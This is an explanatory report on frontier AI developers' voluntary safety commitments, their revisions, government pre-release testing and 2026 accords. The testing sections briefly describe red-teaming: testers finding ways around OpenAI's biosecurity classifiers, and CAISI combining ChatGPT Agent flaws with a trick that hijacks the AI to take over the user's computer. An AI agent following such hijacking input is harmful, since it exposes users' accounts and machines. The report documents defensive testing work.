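The two assessments produce almost the same ranking, but they are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks. They also cover different versions of the frameworks. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

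The index's overall scores partly reflect the institute's own politics. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy therefore loses credit for safety. The framework grades are less open to this objection, and the reviewers' complaints resemble SaferAI's: few numerical thresholds, little independent checking, and uncertainty about who can stop a release. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

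### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, at the full production launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available to its hundreds of millions of free users.

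Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken the promises it made to the White House and at Seoul. A week later, 22 days after releasing the model, Google published a short model card with only a brief section on safety. A policy expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager", while Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google published the details of its dangerous-capability tests on 28 April. It had found significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but judged that they were not yet dangerous.

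In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust", according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

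Google can defend its timing by pointing to the wording of the Seoul commitments. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they were keeping their commitments, but they did not promise to publish test results by the day of release, and they did not define "deploying". The parliamentarians' letter addressed both gaps by asking Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable.

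Google's reply is weaker on who did the testing. The commitments require companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. The April document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, along with the AI Security Institute, only after TIME asked. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, so calling a model "experimental" while offering it to everyone defeats the report's purpose.

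Criticism may have sped up the disclosure. Google had planned to publish the model card at the production launch, but released it a week after Fortune's article, while the model was still in preview.

Other signatories also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool for producing long research reports, 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so this omission probably did not breach their wording. xAI had no such excuse. It had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and had still published no safety report by late August.

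### Exceptions for less careful rivals

Under the Seoul text, a company that cannot make a model safe enough must hold it back, whatever its rivals do. Several companies have since written an exception for competition into their frameworks.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were firm. OpenAI's revised framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in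 response to what competitors do.

The way a company defines a threshold can have a similar effect. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular attack. Taken literally, this means that once a rival has released a model offering the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the attack. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem because its baseline is always the tools available in 2021.

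One reasonable argument for these exceptions is that if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, holding back a second one prevents less harm, and the careful company loses customers and influence. But a second model gives criminals another set of safeguards to try to break. And if every company may relax its precautions as soon as one does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them, which is the problem a joint pledge is supposed to solve.

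In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they could support slowing or pausing development, but none offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that each attached a similar condition: well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

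Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. In the new version, several of the strongest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it would promote but could not promise to follow alone.

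Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post accompanying the new policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. More capable models would also need some safeguards that probably no single company could provide alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

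Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause.

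Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new obligations. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own protections are worse.

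Neither promise applies in the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race against one careless rival, where it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone, though Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against that risk.

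Anthropic has also kept changing how it measures automated research. Under the old policy, a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher would have required the company to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February rewrite removed that lower threshold, and Anthropic revised the remaining one in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and the ability to automate research is hard to define. But if a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have little reason to expect the threshold to stop a model.

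The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's first recommendation for Anthropic is to reverse the change.

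Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they argue that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a real pause might have alarmed governments into acting. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a risk report and defending the release anyway will not have the same effect. They add that if competition really is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

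The new policy is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed at Seoul. Anthropic agreed to set up processes for developing and deploying models only if the remaining risk stayed below its thresholds, and that commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic can reply that the commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why, as it did at length, but allowing itself to go ahead above the threshold is more than a change of approach.

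Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Anthropic's decision cannot have caused all of this, because OpenAI had revised its framework the year before.

### Has a framework ever held back a release?

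The clearest case of a framework restricting a release comes from Anthropic. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that to comply, it developed classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. When it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

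This is Anthropic's own account, but it is believable because the company wrote the requirement before it built the models, and the classifiers took real work and restricted what customers could do. But the credit belongs to Anthropic's framework rather than the Seoul commitments, because the company had adopted the framework eight months before the summit.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also relaxed part of the requirement, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect a model from theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the safeguards than if an employee stole the model.

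Examples of delayed releases are harder to find than examples of restrictions. Anthropic lists better safeguards and imitation by other companies among its policy's achievements, but no postponed release. In the current version, it writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, "has not yet arisen", so its promise to pause had not been tested when the company dropped it.

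xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI released its final framework in August without those thresholds. The draft thresholds evidently did not stop the release of Grok 4, though the dates do not prove that xAI removed them because of the model.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of a danger for which its safety framework had no threshold. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The framework Anthropic had adopted in February covered biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but no longer mentioned hacking. The decision suggests that Anthropic's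 managers will sometimes restrict a product on safety grounds when no written rule requires it. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, relying on export controls rather than any promise the company had made.

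## Does government testing before release change how models are released?

Government testers have found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and the companies fixed some of them around the time they released the models. But no government test result is publicly known to have stopped or postponed a release. The US government did hold back models from both companies in the summer of 2026, using an export order and an informal request, but it published no test results to justify either.

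### From access to a release decision

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Leading developers have since let it test models before release, though this is voluntary, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum in August 2024 with the body now called CAISI. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the agreements would give the government access to major new models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the two older agreements continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

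Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Asking an ordinary model for help with hacking may mostly show how often it refuses. With the refusals switched off, testers can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

Testing safeguards requires a different kind of access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its protections against biological misuse in 2025, along with its internal policy on such misuse and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check users' conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could examine one layer at a time.

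Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's staff in testing models and give feedback through a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Some tests take place in classified settings. For the work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI put together a team that knew both biosecurity and how to attack AI systems.

The testers then tell the company what they found. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week in the summer of 2025. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

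The developer decides whether to release the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to hold a model back. A developer could therefore release a model against the testers' advice, and the public might never hear about the disagreement. The public may also hear less than before about CAISI's findings. Days after President Trump signed an order on AI security in June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

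CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The figure appears to include tests after release and other research, so it is not a count of models tested before release. It also does not measure how many models changed as a result. Cooperation with a testing body does not guarantee early access either, since AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

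### Findings that led to fixes

The three best-documented cases all date from 2025.

| Testers | What they tested | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | May to August, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes |
| CAISI | The security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | July, with early access and then on the released product | Two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day |
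| CAISI and AISI | Anthropic's classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Before release | Findings that Anthropic used to strengthen the classifiers |

AISI's reports led OpenAI to change product settings, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some classifiers. OpenAI does not date each fix, but AISI was already attacking prototypes in May, two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent and three before GPT-5, so some fixes very probably came before a release. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end it could still find ways around them that worked on many different harmful requests, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

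OpenAI might have found some of these weaknesses anyway, since it reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. CAISI's contribution is easier to establish, because OpenAI's internal testing had missed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found that combining them with a trick that hijacks the AI worked about half the time. However, CAISI found the flaws during testing that continued after the launch, so the clearest example of government testers catching something a company had missed did not come from testing before release.

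Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet the requirements of its own safety framework. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both bodies tested several versions of the classifiers before deployment. Here a voluntary framework and a testing agreement seem to have worked well together. The framework committed Anthropic to having a safeguard, and outside testers then showed where it was weak.

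Most of the detail comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. The testers support the companies' accounts. The AI Security Institute directed readers to both companies' posts, and NIST, in a notice, credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". But neither government has published a full list of what its testers found, so outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses the companies did not fix. OpenAI does not report postponing either of its 2025 launches because of the tests.

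### The order of 2 June 2026

Until 2026, the US government asked for access to models and gave advice. It became more demanding after April of that year, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software.

The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May to watch Trump sign an order on testing, then cancelled the ceremony. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Musk's company, xAI, had agreed to CAISI testing earlier that month. The draft order proposed giving the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

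The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

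The 30 days come before the company releases the model to its trusted partners, though many people took them to be a delay before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not limit how long a model may then stay with those partners, so a company and the government could agree to keep it from the public indefinitely.

The order also covers less than CAISI does, because its threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet the threshold, because it is classified.

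### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. A letter dated 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

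Anthropic disabled access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government had ordered it to cut off only foreigners, but American customers lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality.

The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a controlled product reaches people who are not supposed to have it. The word "now" suggests that officials thought the risk had fallen. DW reported that Anthropic would work with the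 government on a protocol and make Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. The shutdown had lasted nineteen days.

The legal basis was doubtful. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule fits AI models poorly. A foreigner who can query a model has potential access to answers it has not yet generated, and the bureau that administers the rules has said that potential access does not count as an export. The department could in theory have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025.

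### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted OpenAI to restrict its next model. OpenAI complied the next day by releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

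OpenAI's limited preview is the best evidence so far that a government request changed a release, because the company said publicly what it would otherwise have done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model was launching in limited preview "at the request of the US government" instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. He also told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

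OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear for acting as it did. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But OpenAI had seen what the government could do to a developer by the time it had to answer the request.

It is less clear what the delay achieved. Officials could justify it by showing that OpenAI fixed a flaw in GPT-5.6 during those twelve days, or that someone secured important computer systems before the public got the model. Without that kind of evidence, the episode shows only that the government can slow a release.

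### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official announced that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not release the document, the testing measures or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

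De Mooy had proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it, but the June order contains answers to few of them.

| De Mooy's question | What the June order provides | What outsiders still could not see in October |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Even a general description of the threshold |
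| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When the clock starts, who can extend it, and what happens when it runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and the government | The criteria for choosing them |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Nothing | Whether any appeal exists |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing | Which models officials reviewed, and with what result |

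The choice of partners already matters commercially. Anthropic used to decide for itself who could use Mythos, through its Project Glasswing initiative, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reported that both companies' lists would need explicit government approval. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy. A bank left off the list has to wait, without knowing why, while others can use the model to find holes in their own software before attackers get similar tools.

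It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. AI rules could do the same. De Mooy also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop the release and give their reasons.

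### Britain temporarily loses access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

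Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. AISI had tested Anthropic's safeguards before release in 2025, but it could not insist on seeing the new model because its access depended on Anthropic's consent and, in practice, on Washington's.

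The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The same month, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. This sounds more like an obligation than anything in the June order. The announcement came soon after an accord in which companies agreed to hire outside auditors.

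### Is this licensing under another name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote the October list of open questions. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. The administration now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it, although Congress never gave it that power. Companies can formally decline to take part, but developers know what happened to Anthropic in June, which makes declining harder.

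Conner also worries about favouritism. Officials applying secret criteria could approve one company's model while delaying a competitor's, or give one political party early access and not the other. There is no evidence that they have done either. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, so Anthropic had reason to wonder whether officials would treat it fairly. Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But Conner wants a law that requires the government to disclose such a decision and lets courts review it.

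Some free-market critics agree that the system is less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Lennett quotes, argued that the order continued a "fiction of 'voluntarism'" and could give officials influence over much more than security. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that most staff at AI companies lack the security clearance needed to learn how the system works. Senator Bernie Sanders complained instead that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

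Both complaints can be right. The order gives officials no power over a careless developer that refuses to take part, but they can still use, or threaten to use, other laws against any developer they choose. A company's treatment may then depend less on how dangerous its model is than on how well it gets on with the White House.

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system. A White House official told CNBC that companies take part by choice and officials do not approve releases, The Next Web reports. The order's wording supports this, and the order invokes no statute. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" argues that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit that rested on the order alone.

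Supporters of voluntary testing add that it gives officials time to prepare without creating a new regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this case in May, before Trump signed the order. It cited a proposal for companies to give CAISI access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. But the institute also warned that a regulatory "choke point" would inevitably become a tool of political power. Its argument therefore supports the kind of testing CAISI had done since 2024 much better than it supports government approval of a company's partners.

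Large developers may also have their own reasons to cooperate. The Just Security article argues that the order lets the leading companies share control of the market with the White House, because they help design the framework and choose the partners. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published a policy paper on frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. A company that expects to pass such evaluations easily might welcome them, especially if smaller competitors would struggle.

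"Voluntary" accurately describes the June order, but not what happened to Anthropic. For nineteen days Anthropic literally needed a licence, and Lutnick used that word when he announced that it no longer did. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. The best test of the government's position would be whether a major developer could refuse a request like the one OpenAI received and release its model without retaliation.

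The framework could become harder to avoid even if no developer ever refuses. Ropes & Gray expects that if most companies take part, people may come to see review as part of reasonable care. A company that skipped review and then had a serious accident would struggle to explain its decision.

### Assessors inside the companies

Government review can inform officials while the public learns nothing. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs promotes industry self-regulation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between review and accountability is useful. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let private assessors work inside the company and publish their findings.

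Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, an arrangement that gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations.

| | Government review under the June order | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
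|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Federal officials, with the NSA choosing which models are covered | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Covered models, for up to 30 days before release to partners | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who can publish | Not stated in the order | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Each organisation independently |
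| What the company can hold back | Whatever the confidentiality terms protect | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can also request delays |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank for its regulator. The comparison overstates METR's power, because an examiner's agency can penalise the bank, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. METR can put pressure on Anthropic mainly by publishing, so the limits on what it can publish matter a great deal.

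Some redactions are necessary, but a company may be tempted to treat an embarrassing finding as confidential. Anthropic's promise to ask METR for only narrow redactions offers some protection, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's right to request delays could matter more than its right to redact. If an assessor finds a problem before a launch and agrees to delay disclosing it, customers may learn of it only after they have started relying on the model, as happened with Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using four organisations makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement and skills, but each works within an agreed scope, so all four could miss a problem outside those scopes.

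Assessors embedded in a company for months may learn whether managers listened to a warning, which a short test cannot show, as well as whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI concluded from its work with CAISI and AISI that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release. Both arrangements are too new to have much of a record. The most useful report from either would describe a problem that an assessor raised before a launch and what the company's managers decided to do about it.

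## What happens when a company breaks a voluntary commitment?

A company that breaks a voluntary AI commitment usually faces no penalty for that alone. It suffers only if it also broke a law, misled customers or investors, or attracted bad publicity. Even then, somebody has to notice the breach, and somebody with authority has to decide that it was one. The White House accord of September 2026 settled very little of this.

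### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

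Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). The draft came from one of the signatories. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before. Politico's sources called him its chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The companies therefore had a large part in wording the commitments that others would hold them to, and the process took about a week.

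*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four commitments. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

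Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord.

### What the December deadlines require

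The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published five deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last two columns of the table below are inferences from the published terms.

| What each company promised | Deadline | Who could notice a breach | Who would judge it |
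|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Staff, who would know whether the team has any real power | The board committee |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Anyone, if the company names the auditor | The task force or the public |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Anyone | The task force or the public |
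| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The internal team and the auditor | The board committee |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | Directors | Probably nobody, since a company only has to aim for it |

A company can meet most of these deadlines by appointing someone or publishing something. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and give the auditor little to examine for a year because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last promise is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. A company that missed that date could still claim to have kept the promise.

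The auditor is the person most likely to discover that the controls don't work. But the company hires the auditor, and the reports go to the company's board. News accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the reports or send them to the government. If a board ignored a bad report, outsiders might learn of it only from a leak or an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by giving access to embedded assessors who can publish their findings.

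It is also unclear who in government would decide that a company had broken the accord. Trump suggested in September that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The officials who have since dealt with the companies belong to the task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers to report on several risks, including "model control and accountability". If the 120 days run from the charter, they end in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline, so the task force may be finishing its work just as the first breaches become visible.

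Trump told reporters that the government would "nab" people who used frontier models for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That threat was about misuse, and it does not clearly apply to a company that fails to hire an auditor. The White House also has political reasons to go easy on the signatories. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. Nobody has shown that donations influenced the accord, but they are a good reason to want someone outside the White House to judge whether companies keep their commitments.

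### The Paris Call

The signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 answered some of these questions differently.

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed both | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Companies that signed only this one | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face and several smaller firms |
| Who could notice a breach | An internal team and an auditor | Independent evaluators "where appropriate", readers of published test results, and whistleblowers |
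| Who would judge it | A committee of the company's board | "Competent national authorities" |
| What would follow | Not specified | Not specified |
| Deadlines | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

The Paris Call at least relies on authorities outside the company to judge compliance. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This helps only in countries whose authorities have such standards. For the American signatories, the most important authority would presumably be the US government, which did not sign, although Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

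The most useful promise in the Paris text is to publish evaluation findings. According to the copy on Government.nl, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive ones in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. Researchers could then see when one developer had skipped a test that another had run. But nobody has a deadline for building the repository or responsibility for running it, and the signatories did not define "non-sensitive".

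They were more cautious about incidents and compensation. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments likewise only recognise the need for laws that clarify who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Their firmest promise is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

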